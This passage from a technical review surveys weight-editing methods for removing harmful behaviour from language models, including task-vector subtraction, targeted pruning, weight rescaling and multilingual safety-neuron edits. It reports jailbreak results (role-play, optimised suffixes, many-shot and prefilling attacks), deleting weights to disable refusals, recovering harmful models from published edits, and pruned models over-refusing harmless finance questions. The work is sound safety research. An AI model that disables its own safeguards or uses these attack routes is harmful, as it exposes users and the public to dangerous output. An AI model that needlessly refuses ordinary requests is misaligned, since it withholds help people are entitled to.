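The definition fits some harmful behaviours better than others. Requests for help with a crime form a fairly distinct set of inputs, although the boundary is fuzzy. Sycophancy has no distinct set of inputs, because a user can state a mistaken belief in a conversation about any subject, such as tax or gardening. An edit against sycophancy has to change the model's answers in those conversations while preserving its knowledge of the subject. Strict disentanglement can't describe that edit, because the wanted and unwanted behaviours occur on the same inputs.

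### When negation works

Whether subtraction works depends heavily on how the task to be removed relates to the task to be kept. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, that sorts inputs into two classes. It proves that subtraction works if the two tasks are unrelated or if they conflict, meaning that getting better at one makes the model worse at the other. The guarantee does not cover aligned tasks, where learning one helps with the other.

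Their illustration uses two datasets of coloured handwritten digits, and the task in each is to decide whether a digit is odd or even. In the aligned version, odd digits tend to be one colour and even digits another in both datasets. In the conflicting version, the second dataset swaps the colours. In the unrelated version, colour predicts the answer in only one dataset. The group added the vector for task 1 at full strength, tried a range of strengths for task 2, and looked for the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

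| Relation between tasks | Best coefficient for task 2 | Accuracy on task 1 (keep) | Accuracy on task 2 (remove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% |
| Conflicting | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% |
| Aligned | 0.0 | 95.20% | 90.51% |

For aligned tasks the best coefficient was zero, because every subtraction tested lowered performance on the task worth keeping at least as much as on the other. The result for unrelated tasks is what forgetting should look like, since guessing gets 50% on a question with two answers. By contrast, the model with 4.97% accuracy is wrong almost every time, so it must still be using the colours, but in reverse.

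A harmful fine-tune probably contains a mixture of these cases. Answering a request for malware conflicts with refusing it, but writing good malware and writing good software are closely aligned. A vector from a dataset of well-written malware could therefore contain much that a programmer would want to keep. Li and colleagues tested their conclusions on an unlearning task with Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, but their proofs cover only the tiny classifier.

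They also proved that low-rank or sparse versions of a task vector keep nearly the same guarantees, which supports the common practice of discarding most of the vector.

### Training a vector that interferes less

One way to reduce interference is to limit which weights change during the fine-tuning that produces the vector. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) does this with a method called TaLoS. It scores each weight by the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers, which measures how sensitive those answers are to the weight. Fine-tuning then updates only the lowest-scoring weights and freezes the other 90% to 99%.

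This depends on the observation that weights in a pre-trained model that are unimportant for one task tend to be unimportant for others. When the group deleted the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on one task, accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. A vector confined to such weights makes τᵀ∇f small for most inputs. Each of these weights has little influence alone, but training them together can still teach the model a task. In their conference slides, Iurada and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on assuming that this pattern holds.

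The gains were large for images and modest for text. All the edited models had to keep at least 95% of their accuracy on a control task. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell from 65.47% to 20.61% with ordinary task vectors and to 10.68% with TaLoS. In T5-Large, a text model, it fell from 51.71% to 41.54% with ordinary task vectors and to 37.20% with TaLoS. Fine-tuning the linear approximation of T5-Large did little better than ordinary task vectors, reaching 41.37%. Iurada and colleagues conclude that removing a language task without harming others is inherently harder than removing an image task. TaLoS also cut peak memory for T5-Large from 30.0 to 12.1 GiB.

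None of these tasks was a harmful behaviour. The harmful behaviour a model already has may also depend mainly on sensitive weights, which a TaLoS vector doesn't change. The T5 accuracies did fall below their starting level, so subtraction evidently removed some of what the original model could do, but far from all of it.

### Removing the shared part first

Another way to reduce interference is to clean up the vector after training. Imagine a model with only two weights, the first controlling general fluency and the second controlling toxicity, and suppose the original model is θ_0 = (10, 4). Fine-tuning on toxic comments makes it better at writing comments as well as more toxic, so the vector is τ = (2, 3). Subtracting it at λ = 1 gives

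(10, 4) − (2, 3) = (8, 1)

The model is less toxic and less fluent. Now suppose someone has fine-tuned another copy on Roman history, and that its vector lies entirely along the fluency axis. The part of τ that points the same way is (2, 0). Removing this shared part from τ leaves (0, 3), and

(10, 4) − (0, 3) = (10, 1)

The toxicity is just as low as before, and the fluency is intact.

Real weights have no such labels, so the editor must find the shared part by comparing fine-tunes. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) does this one matrix at a time. The columns of a weight change determine the directions in which it can alter the layer's output. For task vectors 1 and 2, let P₁ and P₂ be the matrices that project onto those directions. Applying P₂ and then P₁ leaves a direction unchanged if both task vectors can produce it, and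 shrinks it otherwise. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue of P₁P₂ for that direction, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between the matching directions.

Directions with an eigenvalue above 0.85 count as shared, which allows a mismatch of about 23 degrees. The method subtracts the toxic vector's projection onto the shared directions and keeps the rest as the "unique" component. This makes sense only for low-rank changes, because a full-rank square matrix can alter the output in every direction, so every direction would count as shared.

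The group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on two toxicity datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, to get two toxic vectors. For comparison, they downloaded seven other fine-tunes of the same model, trained on data such as physics, Roman history and general instructions. They removed from the toxic vectors what they shared with these other fine-tunes, then subtracted the remainder from the base model.

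| Edit | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain task vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique component only | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The third row has two ability scores because it describes two edits, one for each toxic vector. On ToxiGen, the plain vector removed only 6 points of toxicity, while the unique component removed 47. The "47%" reduction in the paper's abstract is actually 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original score. The plain vector did better on RealToxicityPrompts, where it cut toxicity by two thirds. Its main fault there was that it damaged the model's abilities. For example, the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, fell from 39.0 to 30.1.

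The figures for rival methods come from the paper that introduced Model Surgery, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap between the plain vector and the unique component. Model Surgery did about as well as decomposition. It changes selected rows of the weight matrices without using a task vector, but it needs access to the model's activations.

The choice of comparison models matters too. In a separate test, Damirchi and colleagues found that ability scores fell more slowly as they added comparison models, and that a pool of only two gave the worst results. The method could also fail to remove toxicity if several of the comparison models had become more toxic, because it would then count toxicity as shared.

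Contrastive weight steering has a similar aim, but it fine-tunes one copy of the model towards a trait and another away from it, then takes the difference between their weights.

### Combining the weight step with an activation step

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek et al., 2024) shrinks the harm vector more crudely. It fine-tunes on harmful questions and answers, keeps the 10% of entries in τ with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero, and subtracts what remains.

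A second step changes the activations. For each of about 30 harmful questions, the researchers run the model once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, record every layer's activations at the last token, and find the main direction in which the pairs differ. While the model runs, software adds 0.12 times this direction to the activations at every layer and token, then rescales them to their previous length. Since the weight matrices can't hold a fixed addition, someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get this second step.

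The group tested it on chat models, on models fine-tuned for maths or code, and on a Llama 2 chat model edited with ROME, which changes a single fact by altering one layer. Even harmless ROME edits had raised that model's attack success rate on AdvBench from 19.81% to 25.19%. In edited models, the group subtracted the harm vector only from the edited layer and its neighbours. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4.

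| Model | Before | Full harm vector | Trimmed harm vector | Activation step only | Trimmed vector and activation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 19.81% | 21.73% | 12.88% | 14.62% | 6.15% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.96% | 63.08% | 39.81% | 44.23% | 24.23% |
| WizardMath | 79.62% | 50.77% | 51.35% | 79.62% | 37.69% |
| LlamaMath | 56.73% | 35.96% | 20.00% | 49.81% | 15.58% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.19% | 59.81% | 62.12% | 88.08% | 51.54% |
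| Llama 2 chat after harmless ROME edits | 25.19% | 17.12% | 12.31% | 15.38% | 5.96% |

Subtracting the full harm vector, which is plain task arithmetic, made the two chat models worse in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. It helped all three fine-tuned models considerably, and trimming the vector made a large difference to only one of them. This may be because subtraction only has to restore safeguards that the fine-tuned models lost, which is also RESTA's modest aim, whereas it has to improve a chat model beyond its original state. But that can't fully explain the results, because the plain vector worked on GPT-2, which also had to improve on its original state.

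On the chat models, the weight and activation steps each helped by a similar amount, and together they did much better than either alone. On the fine-tuned models, most of the improvement came from the weight step, and the activation step alone did not help WizardMath on this dataset. Even after both steps, EvolCodeAlpaca complied with about half the harmful requests.

The method did little damage to the models' other abilities. The Llama 2 chat model's MMLU score went from 0.469 to 0.456, and WizardMath's GSM8K score from 0.820 to 0.810. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama 2, which is unusual for a safety edit, and rose slightly for Mistral. One of the five safety datasets, NicheHazardQA, deserves less weight because the group made the harm vector from all its questions and then tested on them.

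### Practical limits

The editor first has to train and store a model that complies with harmful requests. This can take little data, as RESTA's 100 examples show. Even if the editor later deletes that model, anyone with the original and edited checkpoints can recover the direction of the harm vector, since θ_0 − θ' = λτ, and add it to the original model. Developers who edit a public model and publish the result therefore allow others to approximately reconstruct the harmful one.

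The harm vector and the model that receives it must also come from the same original checkpoint. A shared architecture only guarantees that the subtraction can be computed. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 may do different things in two separately trained models, and a change that reduces toxicity in one would be close to noise in the other. Fine-tuned copies of the same checkpoint mostly avoid this problem because they start with identical neurons. An editor can therefore reuse one safety vector across many fine-tunes of the same chat model, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, but must make a new one for a new model family. Bhardwaj and colleagues also computed separate vectors for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and left transfer between models to future work. Neither they nor Hazra and colleagues tested a model larger than 7 billion parameters.

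The right strength, λ, is hard to predict. RESTA used 0.5, the best values for CLIP were usually below 1, and Hazra and colleagues used values between 2 and 3. These numbers are not comparable, because λ multiplies a task vector, τ, whose length depends on how long the harmful fine-tuning ran and at what learning rate. If τ doubles in length without changing direction, the right λ halves. Trimming 90% of the entries shortens τ, which allows a larger λ.

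The amount of trimming also matters. On DangerousQA, a set of about 200 toxic questions, the attack success rate of the Llama 2 chat model after the weight step was 8.5% with nothing subtracted, 6% with the largest 10% of entries subtracted and 9% with the largest 40%. Those differences are only a handful of answers, but the MMLU score fell steadily as the share of entries subtracted grew.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) applies subtraction to models that control robots. It sets the strength to the smallest value at which the robot never succeeds at the unwanted skill, and breaks ties by average success on the other skills. This rule prioritises removal regardless of the damage, which makes sense for a skill a robot must never use. For a general chat model, limiting lost ability should take priority, because most users will never ask for anything harmful.

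## Sparse localisation: finding and changing the few weights that matter

Sparse localisation changes only the few weights scored as most important to the harmful behaviour, whereas a task vector changes nearly every weight in the model, including many unrelated to that behaviour. The scoring methods come from research on model compression, which makes models smaller by deleting their least important weights.

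### From compression to safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that make Llama 2 chat models refuse. One of their scores, called SNIP, is

I = |W · ∂L/∂W|

L is the loss on a given response, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Multiplying a weight W by its gradient ∂L/∂W estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Another score, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its inputs, so it needs no gradient.

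Many weights that matter for refusing also matter for writing sentences. Wei and colleagues therefore scored each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected those that ranked high only for refusing. Deleting these weights, about 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks changed little.

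Wei and colleagues also tried freezing these weights so that fine-tuning couldn't change them, but this protected the models only against small amounts of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may create new routes to a harmful answer that bypass the frozen weights. The researchers hoped future alignment training would tie safety more closely to a model's useful abilities, which would make it harder to remove.

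### Scoring the harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues, a group that includes Wei, looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers. Their method, Behaviour-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), keeps the sign of the score:

I = W · ∂L/∂W

Suppose W is 0.5 and the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer is −0.4, so the score is −0.2. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −0.5, and −0.5 × −0.4 = +0.2, so the loss rises by about 0.2. The model becomes about 18% less likely to give that exact answer, since e^(−0.2) is 0.82. A negative score means the weight makes the harmful answer more likely, and a positive score means it makes the answer less likely. This is an estimate that assumes the loss changes linearly with the weight and nothing else in the model changes.

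For the preservation set, Orgad and colleagues use the absolute value of the score, because they want to protect any weight with a strong influence on ordinary tasks in either direction. Four invented weights show how the two scores combine:

| Weight | W | Gradient on harmful answers | Signed score | Absolute score on harmless examples | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Delete |
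| B | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.24 | 0.30 | Keep, because ordinary tasks need it |
| C | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.30 | 0.02 | Keep, because it holds back harmful answers |
| D | 0.01 | −0.9 | −0.009 | 0.00 | Keep, because it has little effect |

Without the sign, C would have the highest score for harmful answers, and deleting it would make the model more harmful. Orgad and colleagues delete weights like C to disable a model's refusals for testing.

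The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Disable refusal in a copy of the model and collect its answers to harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues used 412 for scoring and 100 for validation.
2. Compute the signed score of every weight, averaged over the harmful answers.
3. Compute the absolute score of every weight on 412 harmless examples.
4. Take the fraction q of weights that most strongly support harmful answers, and remove from this list any weight in the top fraction p for harmless examples. The remaining set is S(p, q) = S_harmful(q) − S_harmless(p).
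5. Set the weights in S(p, q) to zero. Try several values of p and q, and choose the setting with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, among those that keep the StrongREJECT score below 0.1 on the validation requests.

If no setting brings the harm score below 0.1, the rule is to choose the setting with the lowest harm score among those that keep at least 90% of the TriviaQA accuracy. Scoring the weights worked better on plain text than on text with the usual markers for the user's and model's turns. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers lead the method to select weights that process the chat format.

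The final edit deletes about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. For Llama 3.1 8B, q was 0.004%, so step 4 must have excluded roughly three quarters or more of the candidates from deletion. Most of the weights that strongly support harmful answers apparently also support ordinary ones.

### How well the deletion worked

Orgad and colleagues tested B-TAP on Llama 3.1 8B and on the 14B and 32B versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5. The table gives StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning.

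| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play instruction, requests in ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Computer-optimised suffix added to the request | 0.281 → 0.002 | Not tested after pruning | Not tested after pruning |
| 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complies | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

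The suffix attack failed on the unpruned Qwen models, so there was no reason to try it on the pruned ones. Llama did worst against the invented exchanges. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama scored 0.245, slightly higher than the unpruned model's 0.218.

A more demanding test combines disabling refusal with prefilling, which means starting the model's answer with compliant words. On the validation requests, pruning cut harm under this combined attack by 82% for Llama, 95% for Qwen 14B and 91% for Qwen 32B, and lowered TriviaQA scores by at most 5 percentage points. Pruning was less effective on the held-out HEx-PHI requests, where Llama's harm score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning clearly damages the ability to write harmful answers, but two of the three models kept a good deal of it.

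The choice of weights matters. Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights of similar size, with the same number from each matrix, and saw almost no effect on harmful answers or useful abilities. Deleting the next-ranked group of weights instead of the top-ranked group reduced harm less and, in Llama, damaged instruction following more.

Weights found using examples of one kind of harm also affected other kinds. For example, deleting the weights found with malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably, but they barely overlapped with those found for TriviaQA. Someone editing a model may therefore not need examples of every kind of harm, which is useful because nobody can list them all.

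### Alignment training makes harm easier to remove

Orgad and colleagues also ran the method on models at different stages of training. For each model, they looked for the largest reduction in harm that lowered the TriviaQA score by no more than 10 percentage points. Under prefilling, that reduction was 57.2% for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 94.9% for the aligned version.

OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, has public checkpoints from each stage of its training, which allow a finer comparison. One of the later stages, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of better responses relative to worse ones.

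| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Harm reduction under prefilling | Harm reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | Not tested |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| After long-context training | 77.6% | Not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

In the OLMo checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning, the edit worked mainly by making the model refuse more, so most of the benefit disappeared when refusal was disabled. From DPO onwards, the edit damaged the model's underlying ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, resembled the earlier OLMo checkpoint. Disabling refusal shrank the edit's reduction in harmful answers from 90.4% to 39.7%.

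Orgad and colleagues call this effect "mechanistic compression". In their view, alignment training concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer weights, which an editor can then remove with less damage. The OLMo results fit this well, but each later checkpoint has also had more training of every kind, so a controlled experiment would have to vary the alignment training alone. The pretrained Qwen models also complicate this explanation because they already separated well under prefilling. They refused many requests too, which suggests that their pretraining data contained some alignment examples.

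Harmful answers were also easier to separate from useful abilities in the larger Qwen 2.5 models. They were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant loss of those abilities at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

### Writing harmful answers and recognising harm

A content moderator needs a model that can recognise a harmful request and explain the danger. Pruned models largely keep this ability, but they rarely use it unless the tester bypasses their refusals, for example by prefilling the start of the answer. With prefilling, pruning lowered Llama's harm score from 0.55 to 0.04, but a judge's rating of its explanations only fell from 4.6 to 4.18 out of 5. The pruned Llama still identified every harmful request, but the share of harmless requests it called harmful rose from 2% to 32%. Without prefilling, it refused every request to explain why something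 was harmful, compared with half before pruning. Qwen 14B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 1% to 99%.

Deleting the weights behind refusal had roughly the opposite effect. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6%, and it wrote harmful answers fluently. Its explanations also got worse, dropping from 4.6 to 3.0, so these abilities are only partly separate. Part of that drop occurred because Llama often carried out the request when it should have explained the danger.

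The few weights behind harmful answers are also spread through more of the model than those behind refusal. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning worked as well as pruning the whole model. Five to seven layers were enough to remove refusal, in models with 32 to 64 layers. Suppressing harmful answers took 16 of the 32 layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models even half the layers weren't enough.

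### Side effects and recovery

Pruning makes the models somewhat less capable. Llama's TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a group of reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction following suffered most, because the pruned models became too cautious. On harmless questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen 14B rarely refused these questions, but after pruning it apologised in 73% of its answers before giving the advice. Finance is a hard test because models learn to refuse related topics such as insider trading, so the effect is probably smaller on most other subjects.

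The same method couldn't cleanly remove factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind TriviaQA answers, the models lost the ability to write harmful answers at about the same rate as they lost facts. Removing facts about nerve agents is therefore likely to do more damage than stopping a model from writing instructions for making them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the idea that separability depends on the model. When models were trained to forget chosen information (unlearning) with the same data and algorithms, those with less entangled internal representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

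B-TAP also finds only part of the mechanism behind a harmful answer. Deleting the chosen weights shows that the model needs them to produce that answer, but they aren't sufficient. Deleting all the other weights stops the model from working, because harmful instructions also require grammar and general knowledge.

The pruned models recovered harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples. Orgad and colleagues then used prefilling to elicit answers and had a judge model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each would be to a criminal. The median for the unpruned models was 9. More of the pruned models' answers got low ratings because they only imitated real instructions, though StrongREJECT sometimes scored these imitations almost as high as the real thing. Pruning therefore leaves an attacker with a somewhat worse model, but anyone who can fine-tune it can undo much of the edit.

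### Pruning before a harmful fine-tune

B-TAP can also reduce emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues used three datasets, one each of bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 more prompts. They used those answers to score the weights, deleted the highest-scoring weights from the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

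A response counted as emergent misalignment if it was badly misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. Pruning reduced the rate of such responses in every model and dataset tested. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour just as well, such as giving bad medical advice, but the behaviour spread less to other subjects. In most cases, pruning weights found with one dataset also helped when the later fine-tuning used another. Pruning random weights had no effect. Targeted pruning sometimes harmed other abilities, most noticeably when the extreme-sports edit reduced Qwen 14B's programming scores.

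A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could in principle prune them this way before offering them. The transfer between datasets is the most encouraging part of the result, because the company wouldn't know in advance what data a customer would use. But all three datasets contain bad advice. The experiments didn't include insecure code, the training data that first produced emergent misalignment, because it rarely has this effect on models that don't specialise in programming.

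The abstract of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributed emergent misalignment to the compression of harmful abilities. The later version treats the two as distinct, because deleting the weights behind harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and by much less than it reduced harmful answers.

### Rescaling weights without gradients

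Chosen weights can also be scaled instead of deleted. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, from October 2026, describes contrast-based weight editing, which multiplies the chosen weights by a factor that the editor picks using validation data. The method aims to stop a model from obeying a particular kind of harmful instruction, such as an order to lie or to give a sexist answer.

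The editor writes pairs of prompts with the same content, such as 25 questions about gender that ask for a sexist answer in one version and a fair answer in the other. The model reads all of them, and the editor records how active each input to each weight matrix is. If n_bad is an input's average activity on the prompts that ask for bad behaviour, and n_good its average activity on the others, the score of a weight is

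score = |W| × (v · n_bad − (1 − v) · n_good)

The group's default v for lying is 0.27. An input with n_bad = 3 and n_good = 1 gets 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08, so the weights it feeds have positive scores. With n_bad = 2, the result is 0.54 − 0.73 = −0.19. An input must be about 2.7 times as active on the bad prompts before its weights score above zero.

The edit changes the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. In Llama 8B this is close to 300 million weights, thousands of times as many as B-TAP deletes. Many of them are already almost zero and are included only to reach 4%. Changing just the weights with positive scores worked equally well against lying. The factor that multiplies the weights ranged from 0.75, which shrinks a weight by a quarter, to −0.5, which halves it and reverses its sign.

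The test for sexism used 116 held-out prompts. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model called sexist.

| Model | Unedited | Fairness prompt only | Weight edit only | Edit and fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 37.9% | 32.8% | 5.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.5% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3 3B | 50.0% | 23.3% | 21.6% | 14.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.4% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
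| Qwen 2.5 3B | 67.2% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| Average | 57.9% | 30.2% | 24.3% | 11.9% |

The edit did only slightly better than a system prompt asking for fair answers, with a difference of two answers on Falcon3. The prompt is therefore the obvious choice for anyone who controls the model's instructions, but combining it with the edit worked much better than using either alone.

When Llama was ordered to lie, the edit raised its rate of honest answers from 31.0% to 87.7% on one benchmark, compared with 83.3% for activation steering. The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically clear in three of the five models tested. It also had the unwanted effect of making four models 8 to 29 percentage points less willing to make false statements for legitimate reasons such as fiction, usually because they corrected the facts instead. In conversations with several turns, two of the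 four models tested were less honest after the edit than before. The edit had no effect on lies that a model told because of an incentive rather than an order.

The edit meant to reduce sexism in Llama also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, although the edit was built without any prompts about lying. The method apparently weakens some general tendency to obey bad orders, which may also be why the sexism edits made Llama and Qwen worse at following harmless instructions about style. Across the five models, those edits lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

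### Safety neurons and carrying safeguards between languages

Other methods select whole neurons. Researchers call a neuron a safety neuron if it seems to help a model behave safely, but they measure this in different ways. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two methods. One compares each neuron's activity in an aligned model and its unaligned base model when both are given harmful requests. The other looks for neurons that are active on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Chu and colleagues instead measure how far the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream points along the direction associated with refusal. They note that an MLP neuron works on one token position at a time and can't compare words, so it can only strengthen or transform a safety signal that is already in the stream.

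Safety neurons may help explain why models are often less safe in languages with little training data. According to *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), models have fewer of these neurons for such languages, and switching them off sharply raises the attack success rate, while switching off random neurons barely changes it.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to extend English safeguards to other languages. They first amplified the English safety neurons, which helped some languages much more than others. Languages with little training data shared fewer safety neurons with English, and amplifying the wrong pattern of activity doesn't correct it. They therefore change the weights that feed the safety neurons, so that a harmful request in Bengali activates them as its English translation does.

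Let W_S be the weights feeding the safety neurons in one layer, X_low the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other language, and Y the neurons' activations for the English versions. The gap to close is D = Y − X_low W_S. The edit Δ is the change to W_S that minimises

‖X_low Δ − D‖² + γ‖X_safe Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The expression before γ is smallest when the edit closes the gap completely. X_safe holds the inputs for harmless requests, so the term with γ penalises any change in how the neurons respond to them. The term with λ keeps the edit small. This is a standard regression problem with an exact solution:

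Δ = (X_lowᵀX_low + γX_safeᵀX_safe + λI)⁻¹ X_lowᵀD

Here I is the identity matrix. The solution takes one pass to compute, without gradients. The method then reduces Δ to a low-rank matrix to avoid overfitting the small set of examples. Any rank from 4 to 512 gave similar results.

An example with one input and one neuron shows the compromise. Suppose the input is 2 for the harmful request, the gap is 1, and λ is negligible. If the input is 0 for harmless requests, the formula gives Δ = 2/4 = 0.5, which closes the gap exactly because 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the input is also 2 for a harmless request and γ = 1, then Δ = 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25. The edit closes only half the gap and shifts the neuron's response to the harmless request by 0.5. Liang and colleagues call the γ term a null-space constraint, but it only discourages nonzero values of X_safe Δ, whereas a strict constraint would require X_safe Δ to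 be zero.

The evaluation used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, machine-translated into seven languages. The table shows how many responses a safety classifier labelled unsafe before and after the edit, for some of the models and languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 61 → 27 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
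| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 → 14 | 64 → 4 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit nearly always improved safety, but Bengali remained the least safe language in every model, and responses in Hebrew became slightly less safe in both Llama models. Scores on multilingual maths and general knowledge mostly changed little. MPO, which trains the model on multilingual preference data, did better than the edit in Bengali on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 25 unsafe responses. Using both methods reduced this to 11. The sparse edit is therefore most useful as an addition to training that takes little compute, or as a substitute when there isn't enough safety data in the language to train on.

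### Does finding a behaviour show where to edit it?

All these methods assume that the best weights to change are the ones a behaviour depends on. The random-pruning test supports this for deletion, since deleting other weights did nothing. But training a region of the model, or solving for new values there, can suppress a behaviour even if that region had little to do with it before.

Research on editing facts raised this possibility early. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could change a fact by editing weights well away from where the usual methods located it. But those methods could have been wrong about the location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They trained models on facts about invented writers while allowing only a random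 10% of MLP neurons' output vectors to change, so they knew where the new facts were. They then tried to make the models forget those facts by training either the same 10% or a different 10%.

Unlearning in the right region gave no reliable advantage over unlearning in the wrong one. Across four unlearning algorithms and two models, the balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge was about the same in both regions, and the wrong region sometimes did better. Five runs of each experiment may be too few to detect a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely because the measured differences were tiny.

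In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location by also testing whether forgotten facts come back. They taught OLMo models the personal details of invented people, confining each group's details to its own random set of weights. They measured how precisely unlearning methods changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method that was given the right weights scored 0.915.

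SimNPO made the models appear to forget email addresses almost as well as the oracle method did. But when Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details, more of the forgotten addresses came back after SimNPO than after the oracle method, and many more came back after two methods that try to locate facts before editing. For phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle method did. SimNPO and the oracle method also used different training algorithms, so location may not explain the whole difference.

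The two experiments are compatible. Many parts of a model can learn to suppress an answer, so checking only the answer can't show which part changed. Changing the weights that store the information seems to make it less likely to return. *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* found something similar in models that had learned their facts in the usual way. Unlearning was more resistant to relearning when the edit was confined to the components involved in recalling facts than when it wasn't localised. Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so their result doesn't contradict this.

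For safety behaviours, the evidence is mixed on whether it matters which neurons are changed. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that training the safety neurons of vision-language models made them safer than training the same share of random neurons in the same layers. But when Liang and colleagues replaced the safety neurons they had selected with a set chosen by another method, Llama 3.2 1B gave unsafe responses 14.9% of the time on average, slightly less than the 17.5% with their own set. Either both methods find good neurons or the exact choice doesn't matter much. Testing a random set would have shown which explanation is right, but their ablation compared only the two selection methods.

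*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests treating localisation as one piece of evidence about where to edit. To check whether localisation helps, an editor can apply the same kind of edit to a random set of weights, matched for number and size, and then fine-tune both edited models on a few harmful examples. If the harmful behaviour returns equally fast in both, localisation has not made the edit more durable.

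## LoRA safety adapters: training a small add-on or correcting an unsafe one

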